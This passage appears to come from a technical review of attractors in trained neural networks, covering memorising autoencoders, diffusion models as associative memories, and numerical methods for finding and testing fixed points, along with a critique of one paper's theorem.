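If the network learns to map each training example to the next one, and the last to the first, the examples can form an attracting cycle. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network this way on 389 frames of the Disney film *Steamboat Willie*. When they gave it random noise and repeatedly fed its output back in, it replayed the film.

Cycles were easier to store than separate attractors. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units stored 100 MNIST digits as a single sequence, while storing them as separate attractors took a network of depth 31, which still missed one digit. This is because a cycle only has to attract over a full round, so some steps can push states apart as long as others pull them together by more. For a cycle of ten digits, the largest eigenvalue over a full round was 0.0034. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the corresponding result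 only for a chain of separate one-hidden-layer networks, each trained on one transition, not for a single network that learns every transition.

### When very wide sigmoid networks form attractors

In *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, Jiang and Pehlevan (2020) derive conditions under which several training examples are attractors at once. They study networks whose hidden layers are so wide that each weight hardly changes during training. The network's output is then approximately a linear function of the weight changes, so they can write down the trained network without simulating the training.

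The derivation uses the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how much a weight change that corrects the output for one also changes the output for the other. If f₀ is the untrained network, the trained one is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ cᵢ(x)(xᵢ − f₀(xᵢ)).

Each term adds part of the correction for a training example, and the kernel determines the coefficients cᵢ(x). At a training example, that example's coefficient is 1 and the others are 0, so the network outputs exactly that example. The Jacobian there is the untrained network's Jacobian plus a term that depends on how fast the coefficients change with x.

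With a single training example, this second term vanishes as the network gets deeper, so the trained Jacobian stays close to the untrained one. The untrained Jacobian has small eigenvalues because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4. The trained Jacobian's eigenvalues are therefore also small, which makes the example an attractor.

The result for a two-layer network trained on several examples depends on their length r, which Jiang and Pehlevan assume is the same for all of them. If r is small, the hidden units stay where the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the network is almost linear apart from a constant. Such a map that fixes two points also fixes the entire line through them. If it fixes n examples in general position, it has n − 1 independent directions with an eigenvalue of 1, and attractors can fail to form. In simulations with ten-dimensional inputs of length 1,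 training on 2, 5 and 8 examples gave about 1, 4 and 7 eigenvalues near 1, as predicted.

The kernel between an example and itself grows with r, while the kernel between different examples stays bounded. When r is large, only an example's own coefficient changes noticeably close to that example, and this contributes at most about 1/2 to the spectral norm of the Jacobian. The untrained network contributes almost nothing, because large inputs push its hidden units onto the flat ends of the sigmoid. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at most about 1/2 in absolute value. In simulations, it fell from near 1 towards 1/2 as r increased, and the network recovered examples despite more noise.

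Ordinary image data can fall on the unfavourable side. The typical input to a hidden unit is r divided by the square root of the number of pixels, which is at most 1 if the pixel values lie between 0 and 1. At an input of 1, the sigmoid is 0.731 and its straight-line approximation is 0.75, so the network is close to linear. Jiang and Pehlevan rescaled their MNIST images to larger lengths and found larger basins. Their analysis explains how the scale of the data can create or remove attractors in a shallow network, but it doesn't cover the networks with ten or more layers that stored hundreds of images.

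### Diffusion models as associative memories

Unlike an autoencoder, which normally runs once per input, a diffusion model runs repeatedly to generate an image, starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. *In search of dispersed memories* (2023) shows that, at low noise, the energy landscape of many diffusion models matches that of a modern Hopfield network whose stored patterns are the training examples.

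The match follows from how these models learn. Training adds random noise of variance s² to each example, which surrounds it with a cloud of noisy copies, and teaches the network to move from a noisy copy towards more probable images. The corresponding energy is

E(x) = −2s² ln Σ exp(−‖x − xₖ‖²/2s²),

where the sum runs over the training examples. If all examples have the same length, this is twice the energy of the continuous Hopfield network in the previous section, apart from a constant, with β = 1/s². The two-vector example there had separate attractors only for β above 2, which corresponds here to a noise variance below 0.5. Generation therefore resembles recall with a gradually increasing β.

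As the noise approaches zero, the only minima left are the training examples. A model that learned this energy perfectly would produce nothing but copies, so new images depend on the network learning something smoother. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, examined how this changes with the size of the training set. They trained models on four image collections at 38 sizes each, from two images up to the full collection, and generated four times as many images as each model had trained on. They sorted the generated images by looking for near-duplicates:

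- A memorised image closely matches a training image.
- A spurious image matches another generated image but no training image.
- A generalised image matches neither.

An attractor should make the same output recur from different starting noise. With small training sets, most outputs were memorised. As the sets grew, memorised images became rarer, spurious ones appeared and then declined, and generalised ones became the most common. The model repeatedly produced one spurious image, a shirt with a single sleeve, although its training set contained only shirts with two sleeves or none.

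A model trained on points from a circle shows what may be happening. With 2 training points, the energy had a minimum at each. With 9, it also had minima away from the training points, and with 1,000 the low-energy states formed a continuous ring. Pham and colleagues therefore interpret spurious attractors as the first sign of generalisation, whereas in a Hopfield network they are recall errors. The one-sleeved shirt suggests that they can be both, since a new image may be implausible. The duplicate test can also miss attractors with small basins, because the model may reach them only once. However, generating eight times as many images as the training set held did not change the overall pattern.

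Calling these outputs attractors stretches the definition, because the noise level, and therefore the map, changes from step to step. In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) define a memorisation basin in a way that allows for this. A state is in the basin if the model will still produce a memorised image even when every remaining step is disturbed by up to a fixed amount. The basin depends on that amount and on the schedule of steps. In a model trained on 4,096 photographs of faces, memorised trajectories became much harder to divert partway through generation. At around the same point, the largest stretching factor of the Jacobian rose far above the others, more sharply than in trajectories that led to new images.

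The transition also occurs in text. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate text by repeatedly replacing random tokens with more probable ones. They replaced some tokens in training and test sentences and measured how many the model restored. With little training data, the model restored training sentences almost perfectly but altered unseen ones. With more data, it restored fewer tokens in training sentences and more in unseen ones, until the two rates were the same. Larger models needed more data to reach this point. The models have no explicit energy function, but in a simplified version with binary units, they show that learning to predict each token from the others creates basins around the training examples without symmetric weights.

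### Privacy and the limits of small training sets

An autoencoder whose training examples are attractors can reveal them to anyone who can run it repeatedly. This does not require starting from a damaged copy of a training example, since random noise was enough for the ImageNet-64 network. Sharing such a network trained on medical scans could therefore amount to sharing the scans. Ordinary use of a diffusion model can also reveal a training image, although Jaziri and colleagues note that these models reproduce only some of their training examples.

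The attractor test for memorised data can give both false negatives and false positives. A network can fit an example closely without making it an attractor, and someone might still extract that example in another way. The text models trained on large datasets also restored unseen sentences as reliably as training sentences. Recovering a sentence from a damaged copy is therefore evidence that the model trained on it only if the model recovers comparable unseen sentences less well.

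The autoencoder results also come from conditions that large models rarely meet. The MNIST network had roughly 37 million weights for 2,000 images (about 1.6 million pixel values), and it was trained until its error on them was almost zero. Large language models are trained on far more data relative to their size and cannot predict most of their training text with near-certainty. They may still memorise passages that occur many times, but the autoencoder experiments do not show how many, or whether those passages would be attractors of any step the model repeats.

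The evidence for large image models is still limited. Pham, Raya and colleagues could not search for duplicates at the scale of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, so they measured the curvature of the energy around a few hand-picked outputs. As in the small models, a copy of a training image had the highest curvature and a more original image had the lowest. These examples don't show how often Stable Diffusion memorises an image or whether its spurious attractors are common.

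## How attractors are found and tested

In a Hopfield network or a memorising autoencoder, the stored patterns or training examples are the obvious candidates for attractors. Most trained networks have no obvious candidates, and their latent spaces are too large to search point by point. Researchers therefore run one of two algorithms from many starting states. The first repeats the network's update step until the state stops changing. The second measures how far the update step moves a state, then adjusts the state to make that distance smaller. The two algorithms can give different answers for the same network, and both can miss attractors or report some that do not exist.

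### Repeating the step

Repetition only requires the ability to run the step f:

1. Choose a starting state z.
2. Compute f(z) and the distance ‖f(z) − z‖ between the new state and the old one.
3. If the distance is below a chosen tolerance, record f(z) as a fixed point. Otherwise, replace z with f(z) and go back to 2, up to a maximum number of repetitions.
4. Do the same from other starting states, and merge end states that lie very close together.

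Fumero and colleagues used this method to compute attractors in a large image autoencoder, starting from 2,000 training images. They set a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and capped the number of repetitions.

Repetition follows the system's own motion, so it finds attractors and almost never finds unstable fixed points, unless it stops too early. In the one-unit network with the step tanh(2z), only a run that starts at exactly 0 ends at the unstable fixed point at 0. The share of starting states that reach an attractor can also be used to estimate the size of its basin. But repetition can't locate the saddles between basins, which Sussillo and Barak needed to explain how an input pulse switches their network from one memory to another.

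### Minimising the movement

Sussillo and Barak's search also finds saddles and slow points. Let h be the latent state of a recurrent network with N units, and F(h, x) its step when the input is x. A common version of the search minimises

q(h) = (1/N)‖h − F(h, 0)‖²,

which is the mean squared change per unit in one step without input. If the task supplies a constant input, that input replaces the 0. The function q is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else.

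Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, though they leave out the factor 1/N:

1. Run the trained network on ordinary inputs and collect its latent states as starting points.
2. Compute the gradient of q with respect to h, keeping the network's weights fixed.
3. Move h a small distance in the direction that lowers q, and repeat until q stops falling.
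4. Treat h as a fixed point if q is zero to within numerical precision, and as a slow point if q is merely small.

This search can follow a different path from the network. For example, if each step of the network maps z to tanh(2z), q is zero at 0 and ±0.9575 and peaks at about ±0.44. A search that starts at 0.1 therefore moves down to 0, while the network moves from 0.1 to 0.9575. The number of searches that end at a point therefore does not indicate the size of its basin of attraction.

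A search can also end where there is no fixed point. For example, the step f(z) = z + z² + 0.01 always moves the state forward. The movement is smallest at z = 0, where it is 0.01, so the search stops there with q = 0.0001. The state takes 16 steps to pass from −0.1 to 0.1, then speeds up again. This can happen where the gradient of q is zero. The gradient equals (2/N)(I − J)ᵀ(h − F(h, 0)), where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of the step at h. If the state still moves at h, the gradient can be zero only when J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, as in the example.

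In their basic forms, neither repeating the step nor minimising q finds cycles. The step −tanh(2z), for example, has an attracting cycle between 0.9575 and −0.9575. The distance moved stays near 1.9, so repetition reaches the maximum number of steps without a result. Minimising q leads from every starting point to 0, which is unstable, and so misses the cycle, the only attractor. To find this cycle, a researcher has to compare states two steps apart or, if the cycle's length is unknown, compare each state with many earlier ones.

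### Linearising around a fixed point

The Jacobian describes the motion around a fixed point once a search has located it. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) approximate this motion by

Δh(t) ≈ J Δh(t−1) + B Δx(t),

where Δh is the displacement from the fixed point, Δx is the change in the input, and B is a second Jacobian that gives the effect of small input changes. Without such changes, only the first term remains.

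A displacement can be written as a sum of eigenvectors of J. Each step multiplies each component by its eigenvalue λ, so t steps multiply it by λᵗ. The time constant 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of steps in which a component shrinks or grows by a factor of e (about 2.72).

| Absolute eigenvalue | Time constant in steps | Size after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
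| 0.99 | 99.5 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 90% |
| 1.01 | 100.5 | 270% |

For a complex pair of eigenvalues, the angle gives the speed of rotation. If the absolute value is 0.99 and the angle is 0.1 radians, the displacement turns once in about 63 steps and shrinks to 53 per cent of its size in that time.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies this analysis. If no eigenvalue has an absolute value of 1, motion near the fixed point has the same qualitative form as the linear motion. The theorem does not give the size of the region where this holds, and it does not cover exact line attractors, which have an eigenvalue of 1 along the line. Smith and colleagues report that this gap has caused few problems in practice.

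At a slow point, the approximation also includes a constant term, the movement F(h, 0) − h, which is added at every step. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 1, a movement of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1 over 100 steps.

Linear approximations also become less accurate the longer they run. Smith and colleagues found that errors built up until the approximate path diverged from the real one, so for the standard method they predicted only one step at a time, starting each time from the network's true state. For each state they used the nearest fixed point, but that point may lie in a different basin from the state. Some behaviour also takes place far from any fixed point. In a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, for instance, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also had to compute Jacobians at states away from the fixed points.

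### When to stop a search

The number of steps needed to get close to an attractor depends on the direction in which the distance to it shrinks most slowly. If that distance is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, it takes 66 steps to fall from 1 to 0.001. If it is multiplied by 0.999, it takes about 6,900. At this slower rate, 61 per cent of the distance would remain after 500 steps and 5 per cent after 3,000, so a search limited to either number would stop early.

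A search that stops when the state's movement falls below a tolerance can stop much too early. As with the memorised images, the distance to the fixed point can be as large as the movement divided by 1 − λ, where λ is the factor by which the distance is multiplied at each step. Suppose a search stops when the squared movement is below 0.00001, so the movement is below about 0.0032. If λ is 0.9, the state is then within about 0.032 units of the fixed point, but if λ is 0.999, it may be 3.2 units away. With λ at 0.999, a run that started one unit away would move by only 0.001 in its first step and stop there.

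The meaning of a tolerance therefore depends on the quantity it applies to. If 0.00001 is the limit for the movement itself, rather than its square, the possible error at a rate of 0.999 falls from 3.2 to 0.01. Averaging over units increases the possible error. In a network of 100 units, q can be below 0.00001 while the state moves by almost 0.032 per step, which at the same rate corresponds to a distance of 32. If these are tanh units, whose values lie between −1 and 1, no two states are more than 20 apart, so the criterion does not constrain the position along the slow direction.

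The same rule can mistake an unstable point for an attractor. If each step applies tanh(2z), a run that starts at 0.000001 moves by only 0.000001 at first, so a search with a tolerance of 0.00001 would report a fixed point near 0. Rules that compare only the directions of successive states can also fail, as happens in some looped models.

Two successive movements are enough for a rough estimate of the remaining distance. If they are 0.003 and 0.002997 long, their ratio is 0.999, and adding up all future movements at that ratio gives about 3 units. Alternatively, one can solve

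(I − J)δ = F(h, 0) − h

for δ, the displacement from h to the fixed point of the linear approximation. This is one step of Newton's method. In the one-unit network, it leads from 0.9 to 0.959, close to the true value of 0.9575. If δ is so large that the linear approximation no longer holds there, the search has found a slow point but hasn't shown that a fixed point exists nearby.

### Searches that missed something

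A substantial share of runs can end in cycles rather than at fixed points, even in a two-dimensional latent space. In *Semiotics Networks Representing Perceptual Inference*, Kupeev and Nitzany (2024) trained one autoencoder on the odd digits from MNIST and another on the even digits. They started each autoencoder from 2,000 random latent points and repeated the step, stopping a run if successive vectors became sufficiently close. In the odd-digit network, 247 of the runs, or about 12 per cent, converged to cycles.

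The plotted points of the cycle lie on a ring. A ring of many points can be a long cycle or a closed curve on which the state keeps moving without ever repeating exactly. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether the state returns exactly to an earlier value.

Kupeev and Nitzany merged duplicates by dividing the latent space into small bins and treating all end states in a bin as one attractor. This can merge two attractors that share a bin, or split one whose end states fall on both sides of a border. They did not check the Jacobian's eigenvalues, citing computational constraints. In two dimensions, however, two extra evaluations of the step near each point are enough to approximate the Jacobian well.

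Searches for unstable fixed points can also be incomplete. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to remember which of eight angles a brief cue had indicated. One network had 128 units and 17 fixed points, a total they knew because they had developed an exact search for networks of this type. They also tried an approximate search that Eisenmann and colleagues had proposed in 2023, and in 20 independent runs it failed to find all 17 within the time allowed.

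### An exact search for some networks

The exact search requires piecewise linear units, such as rectified linear units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. If we assume which units are above their thresholds, the whole step is linear, and its fixed point is normally the unique solution of a set of linear equations. That solution is a fixed point of the network only if it puts the same units above their thresholds as we assumed.

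For example, the step

f(z) = 2 max(z − 1, 0) − 2 max(z − 3, 0)

combines two such units, with thresholds at 1 and 3. Below 1 the output is 0, between 1 and 3 it is 2z − 2, and above 3 it is 4. Solving f(z) = z in each region gives 0, 2 and 4, and each solution lies in its own region. The slopes there are 0, 2 and 0, so 0 and 4 are attractors and 2 is the border between their basins. If the second threshold moves from 3 to 1.5, the middle formula still gives 2 and the last one now gives 1, but neither solution lies in its region any longer. Only the attractor at 0 remains.

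With N units there are 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 units. Pals and colleagues avoid checking most of them in networks whose weight matrix has low rank. The rank R of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. In these networks, any part of the state outside an R-dimensional subspace decays to zero, so every fixed point lies within the subspace. If R is 2, the subspace is a plane, and each unit's threshold is a straight line in it. With 128 units, the lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 128 + 8,128 = 8,257 regions, each corresponding to one combination of active and inactive units.

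In the plane, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For every pair of lines, compute the point where they cross.
2. Record the four regions around that point, each with its own combination of active units.
3. For each distinct region, solve two linear equations for a candidate fixed point.
4. Keep the candidate if it lies in that region.

The algorithm finds every isolated fixed point, stable or not. If the equations for a region have no unique solution, the region may contain a line of fixed points.

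The approximate search starts from a random combination of active units and solves for the fixed point that combination implies. If the solution lies outside the region where that combination is active, the search continues from the region that contains the solution. After a set number of attempts, it restarts from another combination. Pals and colleagues suspect that the search missed fixed points because random combinations kept leading to the same few regions. When they restricted the starting combinations to those that can occur in the subspace, it found more fixed points in at least some cases.

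Even the exact search needs much more computation as the rank grows. For 128 units with one threshold each, the maximum number of regions is about 350,000 at rank 3 and 276 million at rank 5. The search also doesn't apply to units with smooth activation functions such as tanh, and it doesn't find cycles even when it finds every fixed point.

### Directional fibres and learned linearisation

Directional fibres offer another way to search for fixed points when the network's function is smooth. A directional fibre is the set of all states that one step of the network moves forwards or backwards along a chosen direction c, or does not move at all. It therefore contains every fixed point, whichever direction is chosen. The condition leaves the state one degree of freedom, so the fibre usually consists of one or more curves. A program can follow these curves and record each state where the movement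 is zero.

For example, the step that sends (x, y) to (tanh(2x), 0.5y) has fixed points at x = 0 and x = ±0.9575, all with y = 0. If c points along the x-axis, the fibre is the x-axis, and following it leads to all three fixed points. But a fibre can have several separate pieces, and a program that follows only one piece can miss the fixed points on the others.

Smith and colleagues train a second network to supply the fixed points, which removes the need to search for them after training. Their method, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS), trains three parts together. The first is an ordinary recurrent network. The second, the expansion network, takes a state and outputs a point that should be a nearby fixed or slow point. The third is a linear system that computes the next state using the recurrent network's Jacobians at that point. The training loss penalises errors on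 the task by both the recurrent network and the linear system, movement of the recurrent network's state at the expansion network's points, and differences between the two systems' states.

In a test with a 100-unit recurrent network and a three-bit memory task, the linear system ran through a whole trial with a much smaller error than the standard method had when predicting one step at a time. The network had eight fixed points, and a separate numerical search confirmed that the expansion network's outputs matched them. Each typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. This does not show whether the points are attractors, because an eigenvalue in that range could be 0.98, which makes a displacement shrink, or 1.02, which makes it grow.

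JSLDS is also of limited use for explaining an existing network, because it changes how the recurrent network learns and pushes it towards solutions that a linear system can reproduce. The fixed points it finds are therefore those of a network trained to be easy to analyse, and the same architecture trained in the usual way might solve the task differently.

### Fitting a linear system to recorded states

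Dynamic mode decomposition needs only recorded states, not access to the step that produces them. It takes successive vectors x₁, …, xₙ and finds the matrix A for which Axₜ comes closest to xₜ₊₁ over the whole recording. The eigenvectors of A are the modes, and their eigenvalues determine whether each mode grows, decays or oscillates. The method comes from fluid mechanics, where it is used to extract patterns from flow measurements.

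Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) applied it to language models in *DMDINTEL*. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to classify sentiment, hate speech and fake news. For each input, they recorded one layer's feedforward output at every token and subtracted the output for an empty prompt. They then fitted A and ranked the tokens by how strongly the change at each one aligned with the five leading modes. In 10 of 12 comparisons, this ranking recovered more of the words GPT-4.1 had listed as important than a ranking based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. But in four of nine comparisons, masking the top-ranked tokens reduced the models' accuracy less than masking those chosen by either of two other ranking methods. The evidence that these tokens drive the classification is therefore mixed.

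Joshi and colleagues found both decaying and persistent modes in every sentence they examined. This doesn't show that the model has attractors, because the modes come from the eigenvalues of the fitted matrix A, not from the Jacobian of a step that the model repeats.

A linear map fitted to a network's path can have a very different slope from the network's own slope at the attractor. For the first eight states on the one-unit network's path from 0.1, the multiplier that best maps each value to the next is about 1.12. Under this fit the state would grow without limit, but it actually settles at a point where the slope is 0.166. A linear map also can't represent two separate attractors, because it would leave every point on the line through them unchanged.

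The opposite error occurs when there are more dimensions than recorded states. Suppose the recording is the three unrelated vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The matrix that maps the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to zero fits the recording perfectly. All its eigenvalues are 0, so the fitted system has an attractor at the origin, although the data contain no evidence of one. The language-model recordings have the same imbalance, with thousands of dimensions and at most about 100 tokens.

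For the same reason, a close fit to the recorded states is weak evidence that the model behaves linearly. Joshi and colleagues report errors of 6 to 13 per cent in reconstructing the states they used for the fit, and conclude that the linear approximation is quite accurate. A stronger test would be to fit A to the first part of a text and predict the states for the rest.

Even accurate predictions would not establish an attractor, because each token brings new input and a layer does not take its own output at one token as its input at the next. Evidence for an attractor would have to come from changing a state and checking whether later states return to their original course.

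### What a claim about an attractor should report

Five checks would expose most of these errors:

- **Residual.** Report how far the step still moves the state, and whether the figure is a distance, a squared distance or an average over units. The typical movement during normal operation is a useful comparison.
- **Jacobian eigenvalues.** Report the largest absolute eigenvalues at each point, with enough digits to show on which side of 1 they lie. For a large network, an algorithm can estimate them by applying the Jacobian to vectors, without computing the full matrix.
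- **Return after perturbation.** Push the state away by several distances and run the step for several time constants. Random pushes are not enough. In 1,000 dimensions, a random push of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.03 along any given direction. If that direction has an eigenvalue of 1.01 and all others decay quickly, the distance falls to about 0.09 after 100 steps, which looks like a return even though the state is moving away. Some pushes should therefore follow the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
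- **Varied starting points.** Use states from normal operation as well as random ones, and report how many runs reached no fixed point. With 2,000 independent starts, there is still a 5 per cent chance of missing an attractor whose basin contains 0.15 per cent of the starting distribution.
- **Duplicate removal.** State the distance below which two end states count as the same, then repeat the search with a stricter tolerance. End states that move together were probably unfinished runs towards one attractor. If they stay spread out along a line, and the points between them hardly move either, they may belong to a line attractor.

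## The latent vector field of a trained autoencoder

An autoencoder can have attractors even if it has not memorised its training examples. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Fumero and colleagues looked for attractors by repeatedly applying ordinarily trained autoencoders, from small networks for handwritten digits to the one inside Stable Diffusion. They propose using the attractors, and the paths that lead to them, to describe what a network has learned.

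### The field and what reconstruction implies about it

The latent vector field assigns to each latent point z the displacement v(z) = f(z) − z, where f(z) = E(D(z)) is again the repeated step. The displacement can be drawn as an arrow from z to the next state, with length zero at the fixed points. Computing each displacement takes one pass through the decoder D and one through the encoder E.

Good reconstruction makes the arrows short wherever there are data, but a point with a short arrow is not necessarily an attractor. Principal component analysis, treated as a linear autoencoder, is an extreme case. Its encoder measures how far an input extends along each of the k directions of greatest variation, and its decoder adds these directions up in the measured amounts. Decoding any k numbers and encoding the result returns the same k numbers. The field is therefore zero everywhere and no point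 attracts any other, even when k is too small for good reconstruction.

An autoencoder therefore has to be imperfect to have an attractor. It must alter the latent vectors around the attractor so that the changes together move them towards it. Fumero and colleagues attribute this movement to the design and training of autoencoders.

### Five proposed sources of contraction

The first proposed source of contraction is the network's state before training. Fumero and colleagues passed 1,000 random vectors through 12 untrained image networks, each with 10 random initialisations, and found that the outputs always had a smaller variance than the inputs. They interpret this as contraction, but a map can reduce variance without bringing every pair of points closer together. For example, the function 0.5 sin(100z) turns inputs with a variance of 1 into outputs with a variance of about 0.125, but it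 stretches small distances by a factor of up to 50. Untrained networks are probably much smoother than this, but confirming it would require computing their Jacobians.

A bottleneck is a latent space with fewer dimensions than the input. If it has k dimensions, the Jacobian of the full map from image to image has rank at most k, so at most k of its eigenvalues are nonzero. The bottleneck does not limit the size of these k eigenvalues, which are the ones that matter for the latent step. In principal component analysis, for example, they all equal 1.

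Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights during training. The spectral norm of a network's Jacobian is at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices, provided that the slope of the activation function never exceeds 1. Smaller weights lower this bound, and a bound below 1 guarantees contraction. (Rectified linear units and tanh meet the condition on the slope, but GELU and SiLU, which Fumero and colleagues also list, slightly violate it, with slopes that reach about 1.13 and 1.10.) But a network that contracted everywhere could not reproduce two different inputs exactly, so minimising the reconstruction error works against the penalty.

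A linear autoencoder shows how reconstruction error and weight decay balance. If the data have mean 0 and variance σ² along one direction, and the encoder and decoder weights for that direction are a and b, the training loss is σ²(1 − ab)² + λ(a² + b²), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The loss is lowest when ab = 1 − λ/σ², or when ab = 0 if λ is larger than σ². The product ab is also the eigenvalue of the latent step in this direction. With λ = 0.01, the eigenvalue is 0.99 for a variance of 1 and 0.5 for a variance of 0.02. Without weight decay, the network performs principal component analysis, and the latent step leaves every point unchanged. Weight decay makes the step a contraction, but its only attractor is the average of the data. Separate attractors for different kinds of input require a nonlinear network.

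Training with noise has a similar effect. A denoising autoencoder receives an input with random noise added and learns to reproduce the original. If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.1, the best estimate of the original is the noisy value divided by 1.1. This moves values towards the mean, because a noisy value far from the mean is more likely to have come from an original closer to the mean than from one farther away.

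The fifth source is masking, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Fumero and colleagues argue that this makes the network less sensitive to missing parts and so keeps its Jacobian small. This argument is weaker than the one for noise, because the network has to depend more strongly on the visible parts to fill in a hidden part correctly. Low sensitivity to one part of an image may therefore come with high sensitivity to another.

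### The claimed link to the density of the data

The density q(z) measures how concentrated the latent vectors of real inputs are around z, and the gradient of log q gives the direction in which this concentration rises fastest. An earlier result for denoising autoencoders shows why the latent vector field might be related to this gradient. If the noise is small, a denoising autoencoder changes an input x by approximately the noise variance times the gradient of the log-density of the inputs. In the bell-curve example, the change is −0.091x and the formula gives −0.1x. The network therefore moves inputs towards more typical ones. If the latent vector field followed the gradient of log q in the same way, its attractors would be peaks of q, and one could find the most typical latent vectors from the network alone.

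Fumero and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect. They assume that q is smooth, that f is a contraction on a convex region containing all its fixed points, and that training minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the squared entries of the Jacobian. Under these assumptions, they say, the latent vectors of the data are concentrated on the fixed points. They conclude that applying f repeatedly leads to a fixed point where the gradient of log q is zero and q has a local maximum.

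The assumption about contraction allows only one fixed point. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If f multiplies the length of small displacements by at most L, where L is below 1, everywhere along that line, it also multiplies the distance between the two ends by at most L, which is impossible if both ends are fixed points. The theorem therefore applies only to autoencoders with a single attractor, while most of the experiments concern autoencoders with many. It would also follow that almost all the data share one latent vector, which contradicts the assumption of a smooth density. Assuming a separate region of contraction around each attractor instead, as in the one-unit network, would allow many attractors, but the claim about density would still need a proof.

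A step towards the fixed point does not always lead to higher density, although the proof of that claim relies on it doing so. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, half of them close to −1 and half close to 1, and the encoder and decoder are linear. Only the product m of their two weights affects the loss, which is approximately (1 − m)² + λm² with the Jacobian penalty. With λ = 0.25, the best value is m = 0.8. If the encoder leaves its input unchanged, repeated decoding and encoding takes a latent value of 1 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and eventually to 0. This attractor lies between the two groups, where the density has a local minimum. A nonlinear autoencoder might give each group its own attractor, but it would then have two fixed points and violate the theorem's assumption.

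Even a correct version of the argument would establish less than the result for denoising autoencoders. The proof in the appendix is meant to show only that the displacement v(z) has a positive inner product with the gradient of log q, and so an angle of less than 90 degrees to it, not that the two are proportional. For example, a displacement of (0.01, 1) has a positive inner product with a gradient of (1, 0) but is almost at right angles to it. The proof also discards a second-order term without showing that it is too small to reverse the sign of the inner product. The theorem therefore does not justify treating the latent vector field as an estimate of the gradient.

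A more general obstacle is that the peaks of a density depend on the coordinates. Suppose the latent values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attractor is at the peak, 0. Now let the encoder output eᶻ instead of z, and let the decoder first take the logarithm of its input. The new autoencoder reconstructs every input exactly as the old one did. Its attractor is at e⁰ = 1, but the density of the new latent values peaks at about 0.37. A penalty on the Jacobian may favour one set of coordinates over another, but accurate reconstruction does not require the attractor to be at the peak.

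Two smaller results in the paper also need qualification. Fumero and colleagues compare repetition with gradient descent on the squared movement ‖f(z) − z‖², the other search method from the previous section. Near an attractor where the Jacobian is close to zero, the two methods agree, since one repetition equals one gradient step of size ½. The paper makes the same claim where the Jacobian is close to the identity matrix, but there the methods can disagree. If the eigenvalues in two perpendicular directions are 0.99 and 1.01, gradient descent moves the opposite way from repetition along the second direction. One of the paper's bounds on squared error also omits a factor of 2. When an error is the sum of two parts, its square can be up to twice the sum of their squares. For example, two identical parts of length 1 give a squared error of 4, but their squares add up to 2. The correction loosens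 the bound but doesn't affect the measurements.

Fumero and colleagues also tested how well the Jacobian at an attractor predicts the number of steps needed to reach it. In a digit autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space, the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.67. The predictions were worse for starting points farther from the attractor, as expected of a linear approximation.

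### Attractors across bottlenecks and during training

The theory does not establish what the attractors of a real autoencoder correspond to. To investigate, Fumero and colleagues trained 30 convolutional autoencoders with bottlenecks from 2 to 512 dimensions on MNIST digits, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR photographs. They decoded the attractors into images and computed a memorisation coefficient, which measures how closely these images resemble training images. With narrow bottlenecks, the coefficient was high and the networks reconstructed new images poorly. With wider ones, reconstruction improved and the decoded attractors became more varied, with more independent directions needed to account for 90 per cent of their variance.

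Fumero and colleagues describe this as a transition from memorisation to generalisation. The word "memorisation" is misleading because an autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck has too little capacity to store its training set, unlike the very large networks that stored hundreds of photographs as attractors. Fumero and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call the narrow-bottleneck case underfitting. In a separate experiment with a bottleneck of 128, they also found that the coefficient rose as the training set shrank, which is the more familiar kind of memorisation. A high coefficient can therefore result from opposite conditions, too little capacity or too little training data. It also doesn't necessarily mean that the network has stored an example, because an attractor that decodes to an average-looking digit will resemble some training digit without being a copy of it.

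In a second experiment, Fumero and colleagues tracked one MNIST autoencoder with a 128-dimensional bottleneck through training. At intervals, they started the repetition from 5,000 training images, 5,000 test images and 5,000 random latent vectors, and counted the distinct attractors reached. Before training, every run ended at the same attractor. The number then grew, and the counts for training and test images levelled off at about the same time as the test error. The count for random vectors levelled off later. The attractors reached from random vectors also became more similar to those reached from training images.

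The single attractor at the start fits the idea that an untrained network contracts the latent space. The later increase is harder to interpret. Two end states counted as the same if their cosine similarity was above 0.99, an angle of less than about 8 degrees. If an autoencoder left every latent vector unchanged, each run would stop where it began, and this method would count thousands of "attractors" even though none would attract nearby vectors. Better reconstruction brings the autoencoder closer to this case. The growing count may therefore reflect many separate basins, a continuous surface of fixed points, or slow runs that the stopping rule cut short. Pushing the end states slightly and checking whether they return would distinguish the first possibility from the other two.

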